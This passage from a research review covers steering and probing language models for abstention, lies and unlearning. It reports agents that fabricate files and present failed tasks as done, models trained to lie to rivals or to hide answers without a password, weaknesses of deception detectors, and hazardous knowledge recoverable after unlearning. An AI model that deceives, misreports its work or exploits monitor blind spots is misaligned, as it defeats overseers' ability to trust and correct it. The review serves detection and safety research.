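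Averaging over three kinds of question probably cancelled some features specific to each dataset. Averaging probes over four conflicts may have helped Balp-Straffon and colleagues in the same way. Galeone and colleagues had only one kind of question, so nothing would have cancelled.

The choice of layers is another likely reason. Galeone and colleagues steered with their word-based direction in the last six of 26 layers. Du and Hu steered near the middle of their models, as did Lim and colleagues. Steering toward emotions and truthfulness also lost its effect in late layers.

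The studies also counted different replies as successes. Du and Hu accepted any acknowledgment that the question had no answer, such as "undefined" or the name of the error Python would raise. When they counted only explicit refusals such as "I cannot", the effect was at most 5 points in 47 of the 48 conditions they could measure. Galeone and colleagues counted refusals, so their experiment might have made a direction like Du and Hu's look ineffective.

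The difference in counting coincides with a difference in task. "Undefined" is a normal answer to a math question, so a model that has recognized the problem can say so within the usual question-and-answer pattern. A question about a capital city calls for a place name, so the model has to break that pattern to abstain. Du and Hu's steering was also weaker on questions about a passage that does not contain the answer. There it raised the share of answerable questions that the models called unanswerable by 4 to 24 percentage points.

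The choice of model matters too, since Galeone and colleagues tried the mean difference only on Gemma 2-2B. A different direction can steer that model toward refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish questions that Gemma 2-2B declined from those it answered wrongly. Pushing along the probe's direction at layer 19 turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. This evidence is only suggestive, because Galeone and colleagues took the mean difference between two kinds of question rather than two behaviors, and they used different questions.

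### Real facts that the model does not know

Sadeghi and Becker studied abstention with 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about real people, places and works, many of them obscure. The prompt allowed the answer "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and then five more sampled at random.

Sadeghi and Becker counted a question as "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. They called a wrong first answer an uncertain error if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and a confident error if at least four did. They then steered the model toward "unknown" while holding the side effect fixed. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of questions on which the model abstained.

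| Direction | Questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Mean difference | Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Mean difference | Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Probe | Uncertain errors | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Random | Uncertain errors | +7 | +9 | +1 |

Steering worked well on uncertain errors but had little effect on confident ones. In LLaMA, it removed a larger share of correct answers than of confident errors. Stronger random pushes also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones, so it seems that any disturbance can easily change an uncertain answer. Steering with the mean difference, however, produced many more abstentions than random pushes did for the same side effect.

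The probe and the mean difference were closer in effect here than for truthfulness, and they steered Qwen and Gemma about equally well. One reason may be that the models abstained on most questions, and abstentions made up 68–92% of the "unknown" class. The mean difference therefore mainly separates questions on which the model will abstain from questions it will answer correctly. Like Du and Hu's third direction, it is based largely on behavior, so its success is only weak evidence that a representation of ignorance alone would steer the models.

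Sadeghi and Becker also used the probe to decide when to steer with the mean difference. Steering only on the questions that the probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers in LLaMA from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. They also tried steering on every question, but weakly enough to lose only as many correct answers as the probe method did. In all three models, abstentions on uncertain errors rose more with the probe than with this weaker steering. The rise was 29 points with the probe and 25 without it in LLaMA, and 25 and 12 in Qwen.

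Kazei looked more closely at what a refusal direction does to a reply, using 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends. In Qwen3-1.7B, a last-layer probe predicted with 89% accuracy whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, 7 points better than the best classifier given only the question. The words that the probe's direction promoted most were all forms of "as". Most of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had largely learned to detect that the model was about to write such a phrase.

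Kazei compared this direction with two others, the decoder vector of a sparse autoencoder feature and a vector optimized to make the opening words of a refusal likely. The three were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along any of them had much the same effect. A push along the probe's direction, about as large as the hidden state itself, made the model begin its response like a refusal for 97% of the questions it had answered wrongly, but only 30% of the responses ended as refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and went on to answer.

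Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the hidden state, also produced refusals in about a third of cases. All these directions therefore seem to control the first word, after which the model continues the text as usual. A study that scored only the first word would have reported near-perfect control.

Pushing the other way turned most of Qwen's refusals into attempts to answer, but nearly all of these were wrong, so suppressing abstention revealed almost no hidden knowledge. At least 93% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct.

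### Abstaining from a question and refusing a request

Lim and colleagues compared their abstention direction with a safety-refusal direction and found a cosine between 0.25 and 0.68, much higher than Du and Hu's 0.087. But Lim and colleagues removed nothing from the hidden states beforehand, and when Du and Hu skipped that removal, their values ranged from 0.06 to 0.78. The two studies' findings about the models may therefore differ less than their main figures do.

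The two directions led to different replies. On a trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), steering Llama toward abstention produced the reply that there was no record of such a person. Steering it toward safety refusal produced "I can't provide information on that." In all three models, at least 87% of the valid replies under the abstention direction cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise, and at least 96% of those under the refusal direction cited safety.

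The example also shows a limit of the experiment, because steering made the model deny that an answerable question has an answer. The direction also caused unnecessary abstention in open-ended conversation, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold answers. In Qwen, most replies counted as abstentions raised a problem with the question but still attempted an answer.

Lim and colleagues computed the abstention direction entirely from harmless questions, but subtracting it also made all three models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The size of this effect did not follow the cosine between the two directions. A developer who uses steering to make a model less hesitant about ordinary questions would therefore need to retest its safety behavior.

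### Is it a routing failure?

Du and Hu explain a model's answers to unanswerable questions as a routing failure, in which the model has recognized that there is no answer, but this information does not reach whatever makes it say so. The alternative is an encoding failure, in which the model has not recognized that the questions it gets wrong are unanswerable.

A low cosine between the recognition and refusal directions doesn't show whether recognition is routed to refusal. A layer can read one direction and write another, as a single neuron does with its key and value vectors, so the two directions can be perpendicular even when the routing works. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine of 0.20 in Llama 3.2-1B, almost as low as in Gemma, yet Llama refused every question about an invented thing. It answered the questions about real things, so some information about which things are real must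 have reached its output. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this, though they conclude that detecting and acting are independent faculties.

If the failure lies in routing, the recognition signal should be present in the questions that the model wrongly answers. An average AUROC of 0.939 does not show this, because it covers all the impossible questions, including those the model handled well. Du and Hu's behavior-based direction, which points from the impossible questions that the model answered to those it acknowledged as impossible, gives a partial answer. Its cosine with the recognition direction was positive in all eight combinations of model and subject, though the uncertainty range includes zero in three of them. The questions that the model answered therefore scored lower on recognition, on average.

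A model may well answer questions like Du and Hu's two opening examples because it has not noticed the problem. One example is the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and the other is a Python expression that applies a text operation to a number. Across eight models, the recognition direction did comparatively badly on both kinds of question. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions and 0.63 to 0.89 for this type of Python error, but close to 1 for some other kinds. If the wrongly answered questions scored no higher on this direction than their answerable counterparts, the routing explanation would be wrong for them.

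On PopQA, Sadeghi and Becker's probe flagged confident errors 21 to 32 percentage points less often than uncertain errors, so the signal seems to be weaker in the cases where the model does not abstain.

The steering results count against the strongest version of the routing explanation. If nothing in the model used the recognition direction, pushing along it would have no more effect than a random push, but Du and Hu found a large effect. They take this as support for their account, because it shows that the signal can drive behavior. The connection may still be too weak to matter at the signal's normal strengths.

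Du and Hu's pushes do not test this, because they were 5 to 40 standard deviations, far larger than any normal difference. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.939 means that impossible and answerable questions differ by about 2.2 standard deviations along the recognition direction, so a push of about 2 would be more informative. If it changed replies about as often as replacing the question with its impossible twin does, the routing would be intact. If it clearly raised the recognition score but left the replies unchanged, the routing explanation would be much stronger.

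The explanation also assumes that a model answers by default, so recognizing a problem has to interrupt it. Kazei suggests that this is true of Qwen3-1.7B, in which one sparse autoencoder feature marked refusals but none marked wrong answers in the same way. Earlier studies of Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reported instead that these models abstain unless they recognize the name in the question. Such a model can make up an answer when it mistakenly recognizes an unfamiliar name.

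For real facts, Kazei's comparison of two models fits an encoding failure better. On PopQA, a probe on Llama 3.2-3B's hidden state was 25 percentage points better than the question text at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, and the model declined 63% of the questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's advantage was only 4 points, and the model declined 2%. Most of the advantage for Llama remained after Kazei excluded the refusals, so the probe was not just detecting them. Qwen, which seldom abstained, also showed little sign of representing whether it was right, but these are only two models, and their training differed.

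## Deception: probes that recognise a lie and interventions that change one

A model lies when it has the right information and says something else, whereas a model that answers an unanswerable question may simply have missed the problem. A lie often cannot be identified from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one was trained to have the goal, so only that model's denial is a lie. A probe on the models' hidden states told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

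Attempts to change a lie by editing the model's hidden states have had much more varied results, from no effect to an almost complete switch. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers obtained the direction they used for the edit and how they counted success.

### Training a probe on instructed lies

The standard example of a deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). For one training set, they told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be either honest or deceptive, then inserted a true statement as its reply. They left out the statement's last five tokens so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the model's hidden states which instruction it had received. For a second training set, the model played characters with a reason to lie, such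 as an athlete hiding an injury from a coach.

The first set contains only the beginnings of true statements, and no lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes still did well on deception unlike their training data, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the wording of the system prompt used in training, far more than to the layer or the training data. The best single probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each kind of deception was chosen with hindsight.

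### What a high score can mean

When a probe is trained on examples labelled by whether the model was told to deceive, a high score could mean that the reply is false, that the model is playing a role, that it intends to mislead someone, or that it is about to do so. The usual training examples do not separate these possibilities.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misbehavior in AI needs stronger evidence. They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, one from each training set, on replies that resemble deception but are not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing "Wrong Answers Only", or reciting a false excuse as an actor rehearsing a scene. Both flagged fewer than 36% when the model played an alien, or when it paraphrased or translated a deceptive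 line. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the replies and the other probe flagged 4%.

No single meaning fits all these results. The probes cannot be responding to false content alone, because a translated excuse is as false as a recited one. Role-play alone does not fit either, because an alien is as much a role as a peasant, although some of the alien's replies were true, such as its answer that Russia is the largest country. An intention to mislead fits worst, because none of the tasks involved one.

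These false alarms are a serious problem for measuring intent. They matter less for monitoring a coding agent, whose work will rarely contain sarcasm. The tests also use a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether real lies would score even higher.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on replies with identical wording. It used 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that all read "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases the model did know the answer, so the reply was a lie. One detector was a persona direction, the average hidden state while the model played deceptive characters minus the average while it played honest ones. This direction had an AUROC of 0.977 on a separate set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers, but 0.721 on the identical sentences, where random directions reached up to 0.733. It had apparently detected lies about knowledge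 mostly by how the denials were worded.

A second direction did better on the identical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.793. To find it, the researchers put the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and took the mean difference. The direction also beat random directions in Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

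Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by trying to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Half of their 163,016 training examples contain a falsehood, which is usually easy to label because it contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation.

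### Rift: a readable direction that wrote no lies

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a sharp contrast between detecting and producing lies. Three models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, answered questions about 24 facts both honestly and falsely. Because the models have different hidden spaces, Nyoma described each hidden state by its cosine similarity to the states for 48 neutral prompts. A classifier trained on these 48 numbers in one model detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933.

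The lies in this test came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognize the game. Nyoma tested this by training on the fiction game and testing on a bluffing game, or the reverse. The average AUROC across families fell to 0.821, so part of the signal carried over to another way of eliciting lies. He also padded the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones. The classifier still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM, but transfer from Qwen to Phi fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding disturbed Phi's hidden states unusually strongly, so the cause of this drop is unclear.

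The steering experiment used only Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the mean difference between lying and honest states as the steering direction. Adding this direction removed the correct word from all eight honest answers, which at first looked like lying, but the model had replaced "Mercury" with "Harmony" and "Everest" with "Snowfall". None of the eight answers became a specific, plausible falsehood at any layer or strength tested. At moderate strengths, the model said that it was not sure. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases.

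Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled. Eight facts are too few to support this, because a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail on all eight about 6% of the time. The AUROC of 0.933 also measures the performance of the classifier on 48 cosines, not of the vector he added to the hidden state.

The template is a bigger problem for the steering than for the detection. Subtracting the states for plain questions from the states for a fiction game gives a vector that contains a lot of fiction, and "Harmony" and "Snowfall" are roughly what one would expect from adding it. The steering may well have produced them because the vector mostly represented fiction rather than lying.

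Another of Nyoma's experiments also counts against a general rule. He fine-tuned GPT-2 small to lie whenever a trigger word appeared, so that honest and deceptive prompts differed only in that word. Steering from deceptive toward honest states modestly raised the number of correct answers, from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs.

### Spontaneous lies, instructed lies and the position of the direction

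*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much more success with a far larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contains a fact and a question about it. For instructed deception, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit. For spontaneous deception, it gives the model only a motive to deceive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log and learns that reporting an injury would bring heavy fines.

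Spontaneous lies were easiest to detect from the response, where a probe trained and tested on response tokens had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.604 for one on the last token of the prompt. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed lies almost perfectly (0.999), while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones.

Luikham then computed mean differences at both positions, normalized their length, and added them at layers 19 to 32. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication, omission and coherence. The table shows the results on spontaneous prompts at a strength of 1, with coherence in parentheses.

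| Source of the direction | Fabrication, subtracted | Fabrication, added | Omission, subtracted | Omission, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 (100) | 6.2 (100) | 49.7 (100) | 49.7 (100) |
| Instructed lies, last prompt token | 1.3 (100) | 84.8 (97) | 17.4 (99) | 75.5 (96) |
| Instructed lies, response | 2.0 (100) | 41.0 (98) | 26.3 (99) | 70.6 (98) |
| Spontaneous lies, last prompt token | 3.6 (100) | 45.9 (93) | 14.0 (100) | 87.8 (98) |
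| Spontaneous lies, response | 20.4 (99) | 40.8 (95) | 55.2 (82) | 77.8 (91) |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 3.9–7.3 | 44.7–59.9 | 37.1–51.7 |

Steering worked best with directions taken from the last prompt token, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous lies. Directions from the response tokens were weaker, although detection was best there. Subtracting the response direction for spontaneous lies made the model fabricate more. At a strength of 1.5, this subtraction raised omission to 75.4, and coherence fell to 56.

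One possible reason is that the states over a response partly reflect the words of a finished lie, whereas the model starts to choose its answer at the last prompt token. The low AUROC at that token does not prevent steering. Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma also steered well, although it detected truthfulness little better than chance.

Luikham also tested how well subtracting the directions removes lies. Since spontaneous fabrication was rare, he looked separately at the scenarios in which the model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest (matching 28 of 29 scenarios), and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest (matching 25 of 29). Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average, so without this control the two directions would have seemed more effective than they were.

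When the system prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction at a strength of 1 lowered the fabrication score from 91.0 to 6.9. Subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 37.8, and no random direction brought it below 82.7. At half the strength, even the instructed direction lowered the score only to 66.5, so testing only that strength could easily have made the intervention look like a failure.

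Coherence in these tests was mostly above 90 at a strength of 1. The language model's coherence ratings are less reliable for damaged text, where a human rater gave an average of 24 to replies that the model rated at 50.

Luikham's result does not directly contradict Nyoma's, because the two studies used models of very different sizes and prompts that were not equally well matched. Luikham's instructed prompts shared their scenario and most of their wording, so taking the mean difference cancelled much of what was unrelated to lying. The instructed direction may still represent an order to deceive more than deception itself. But subtracting it also reduced lies that nobody had ordered, so it must affect something that instructed and uninstructed lies share.

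The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine of about 0.5 on response tokens, but they were nearly perpendicular at the last prompt token (0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission at layer 35). Yet directions from that token steered both kinds of prompt, so different directions can have similar effects, as with refusal.

### Steering an agent when a detector fires

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied lies told at the end of a longer task. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, received tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken or a file was missing. It could report the problem, or it could guess or fabricate a file and present the task as done. Without steering, half of the 500 test runs ended in deception.

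Their detector uses only the hidden states from before the first step that reveals the outcome. It averages them and compares the result with stored honest and deceptive runs, using a learned similarity measure. Its AUROC was 0.894, and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven steps before that point. A high score from the detector means that a deceptive act is likely to follow. It does not show that the agent already intends to deceive, because the labels describe behavior.

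When the detector flagged a run, the researchers steered it toward honesty at every layer, using the mean difference between honest and deceptive runs, averaged over five types of task. At a strength of 2.0, or twice that difference, honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The detector had flagged 264 runs. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 became invalid. Of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive.

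Li and colleagues report no random control, and Luikham's experiment shows how much one can matter. The honest runs offer a rough substitute. The push turned 56% of the flagged deceptive runs honest and 27% of the flagged honest runs deceptive. If it had merely disturbed the agent, it should have changed both kinds about equally often, so some of the effect probably comes from the direction. The researchers chose the strength of 2.0 after comparing several on the same 500 runs, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would on new runs. They counted invalid outcomes but did not rate coherence.

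The steering vector also did not come from the detector, which only triggered its use. The experiment therefore supports using the two together, much like the probe that triggered abstention in Sadeghi and Becker's models, but it does not show that the agent uses the information the detector detects.

### A truth bit that is easy to read and hard to move

Jayabahu studied a simpler lie, about a single bit. The system prompt gave the value of a flag, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asked for it. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed from trial to trial.

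A truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. The true bit and the answer the model should give are identical for allies, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe learns. They are opposites for rivals, so a probe that has learned the answer ranks the true bits backward. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The low AUROC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

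This second probe had about twice as many examples and needed labeled lies, which a real monitor may not have. It might also just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another version of the game, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it can read a bit that the prompt does not state. But that model lied to rivals only part of the time.

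Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the better probe's direction had almost no effect. None of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful at doses up to 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length, and at most 2 of 1,000 did at doses up to 1.35 times that length. Pushing toward the true bit on each trial did not help either. In a Qwen2.5-14B model trained the same way, however, a dose of 2.18 times the typical length produced truthful answers on 57% of the rival trials in which the bit was 1.

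The probe trained only on allies was useless for detecting the truth, but its direction changed the answers more than the better truth probe's did. On trials where the true bit was 1, it made all of Qwen's answers truthful at half the dose. In a Gemma model that Jayabahu had instructed to lie, it moved the share of truthful answers on these trials between 16% and 93% at layer 32, while the better truth probe moved it only between 37% and 52%.

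Neither direction could be used to turn honesty on or off. At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma, a strong enough push along either one made the model give every rival the same answer, which was truthful only when it happened to match the bit. If a push changed the bit from which the model computes its lie, pushing toward 1 should make the model answer 0. The model answered 1 more often instead, so the pushes seem to have affected the answer directly, though Jayabahu does not settle on a mechanism.

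Ablation did not show whether the model uses the bit, because it never removed all of the information. Removing the better probe's direction did not change the model's answers to allies, but a new probe could still recover the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Removing two to eight dimensions at layer 32 reduced the AUROC to about 0.6, slightly more than the 0.58 that could arise by chance.

### What a failed steering test says about a detector

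A detector's output only has to correlate with lying in the situations where people use it, so the detector need not track anything that causes the lies. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that failed steering weakens claims about a feature's causal role but does not refute its usefulness for detection.

In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments, a supervised probe and a persona direction were almost equally good at detecting a separate set of lies, with AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.977, but the persona direction had a larger effect when used to steer the model. The steering test used 27 role-play scenarios that gave the model an unfavorable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the persona direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the probe's direction lowered it by 0.09, which is not clearly different from zero. This weaker effect is no reason to trust the probe less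 as a detector. The test was also small, with one steering strength, one answer per scenario and an AI assistant as the only rater.

A direction that steers a model successfully is not necessarily a good detector either. The persona direction that made the model hide facts was the one that could not distinguish lies from identically worded honest denials. The steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have worked by changing the role the model was playing.

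Some detectors have no single direction to add to a model's activations as an intervention. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most powerful probe, for example, is a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers at once. Their probes detected sabotage by agents in one set of test environments with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions.

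A detector's errors on realistic cases are a much better measure of its value than its AUROC, which can be high even when the detector makes too many errors. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification.

A failed steering test is evidence against the claim that a model uses a particular direction at a particular place to produce its lies, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether steering there could have worked at all. Jayabahu showed that it could, because another direction at the same layer and a similar strength changed the answers. Nyoma had no such comparison. Luikham also found that a direction from one token position can fail where one from another position succeeds, so a single failure is weak evidence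 about the model as a whole.

How steering fails can also suggest what a probe has learned. If a supposed deception vector makes a model write fiction, the next step is to test the probe on fiction that isn't meant to deceive, much as Gupta and colleagues tested theirs on an actor's lines.

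## Unlearning: knowledge that is no longer spoken but can still be read

A model that lies still has the information it withholds. Sometimes developers want to remove the information itself, because it could help someone build a weapon or because a person has asked a company to delete their data. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) cites the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as one motive. Researchers call removing information from a trained model unlearning. Afterwards the model usually stops giving the unwanted answers, either because the information is gone or because the model no longer turns it into words. In the second case, a detector could still find the information inside the model.

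### How unlearning works and how researchers test it

Ideally, unlearning produces the model that training would have produced without the unwanted data. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a method "exact" only if it matches the distribution of such retrained models. Retraining a large language model for every unlearning request is too expensive, so most methods fine-tune the existing model. They use a forget set of unwanted material and a retain set of material the model should keep.

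Gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while training it as usual on the retain set. Nothing limits how much worse it gets, so the damage can spread to other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a limit. If r is the change in the log-probability of an unwanted answer since unlearning began, its loss is

−(2/β)·log σ(−βr)

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss approaches zero as r becomes very negative, so the pressure fades as the answer becomes less likely. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on hidden states instead of answers. At a chosen layer, it pushes the states for the forget set toward a random direction while preserving the model's performance on the retain set.

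Most tests of unlearning use one of three benchmarks. For TOFU, researchers teach a model biographies of invented authors, make it unlearn some of them, and then ask it about those authors. MUSE measures whether a model can continue passages from news articles and books word for word, and whether it can answer questions about their content. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

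### A direction that the output ignores

In a toy model, the last-layer hidden state has two entries, (x, s), and the vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The tokens' scores are x + 3s and −x + 3s, and their probabilities depend only on the difference, 2x. For x = 1, the first token has a probability of 0.88 whether s is 0 or 5. Yet a probe along (0, 1) reads s exactly. If s encoded a fact the model had been trained to forget, the probe would detect it, but the output probabilities would not reveal it, and steering along (0, 1) would not change them.

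Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a general definition. Let W be the unembedding matrix, so that Wv lists how much a step of length one along v changes each token's score. The direction v is ε-insensitive if there is some number λ such that

|(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε for every token i

A step along v changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. In the example, a step along (0, 1) adds 3 to both scores, so ε = 0. A step along (1, 0) raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, so the smallest possible ε is 1.

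Their theorem compares how much the hidden state and the output reveal about a sensitive fact S. Along v, the hidden state's score is an average that depends on S, written μ_S, plus normally distributed noise with variance τ². Then

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½·log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

information about S in the next token, given the context ≤ ε²·Var(μ_S)

Here N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. If that variance is 15 and the noise has a variance of 1, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits of information about S. The next token contains at most about 0.002 bits when ε = 0.01, and none when ε = 0.

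The first bound holds because anyone with the hidden state can compute the score along v, which is a noisy measurement of μ_S. The second comes from comparing two values of S whose averages differ by Δ. Moving from one to the other shifts every token's score by λΔ, which cancels in the probabilities, plus a remainder of at most εΔ that doesn't cancel. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is therefore at most ½ε²Δ², and averaging over pairs of values gives the bound.

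The theorem's assumptions do not fit a real transformer, because they require noise that is independent of the context, and the context completely determines a transformer's hidden state. The two-token example needs no such assumption. It shows that a hidden state can contain information that the outputs do not reveal, but not that unlearning produces this situation. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the success of current methods mainly to insensitive unembeddings, but they did not measure ε in any unlearned model.

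A mismatch between hidden states and output also occurs in ordinary training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that after 512 training steps of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The model began to express the distinction once its hidden states or its unembedding had changed enough for the two to align. In the two-token example, changing the first token's vector from (1, 3) to (1, 4) would have this effect, because the difference in scores would become 2x + s.

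### Training a decoder on every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden answers in real models by training a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's unembedding and is trained to generate the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They used 80% of the forget set's questions for training and the other 20% for testing. Unlike a multiple-choice probe, the decoder has to produce the answer in free text.

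For example, one MUSE question asks what year a television presenter hosted a stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 of 32 gave the correct year, 2005.

The pattern was similar on all three benchmarks. On TOFU, almost every method tested on a small Llama model, including NPO and RMU, left more information recoverable from the hidden states than from the output. On MUSE, decoders on Llama-2-7B recovered a good deal of the articles' wording after unlearning, even from models that could no longer reproduce any of it. On the biology part of WMDP, rewritten as open questions for Zephyr-7B-beta, gradient difference and NPO brought the output score to nearly zero, but the decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content. RMU did better than NPO on the original multiple-choice test, where the model answered 31.2% of questions correctly after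 RMU and 42.5% after NPO, but the decoders recovered much more after RMU than after NPO.

The experiment lacks a control using a model that never learned the facts, so we can't tell how much of the decoder's score comes from information in the unlearned model. A decoder for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights and trains on answers from the forget set, so it may itself learn some of the facts it later recovers. TOFU has 20 questions about each forgotten author. Unless the training and test questions covered different authors, the decoder had already seen other answers about the people it was tested on.

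In some cases, the models also still gave the answers. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, the leakage score was 84.3 before unlearning and 75.9 after NPO. We would expect the hidden states of these models to contain the answers.

### PARS: training against the decoders

If decoders can find the answers, a developer can train the model to make them fail. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their method for this PARS, short for Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression. It minimizes

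L_forget + α·L_retain − β·L_decoder

where L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and L_decoder is the average loss of decoders on four layers. The decoders learn to recover the forget set while the model changes to make even the best decoder do badly.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with a relearning attack, fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after the attack, and lower is better. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

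| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE wording | MUSE knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | – | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS clearly helped against relearning on MUSE, where the model regained 35% less of the wording than with SAM and scored 10% lower on knowledge. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, but its table does not support those figures. On TOFU, PARS had the lowest score before the attack but only tied with NPO after it.

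After unlearning with gradient difference, the attack raised the MUSE wording score above its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning must therefore have taught the model some new text as well as restoring what it had learned before. Here too, running the same 75 fine-tuning steps on a model that had never seen the articles would show how much new text they teach.

### A readout that finds nothing after unlearning

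Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The method adapts a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question with its options and records the hidden state at the last token of each option. The recognition direction is the state for the correct option minus the mean state for the wrong ones, averaged over questions the model can answer. For a new question, Dingeto treats the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognizes.

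This readout finds correct answers that a model has been made to hide. When Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers, the readout identified the correct option in 70–87% of cases, compared with 28–40% on questions the models could not answer and 25% for guessing. It also worked on two altered versions of Gemma-2-9B built by other researchers. One performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and the other was trained in a way that disrupts its processing of dangerous questions. After unlearning, the readout's accuracy fell almost to its level on questions the models could not answer.

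| Model | Treatment | Correct option recognized | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
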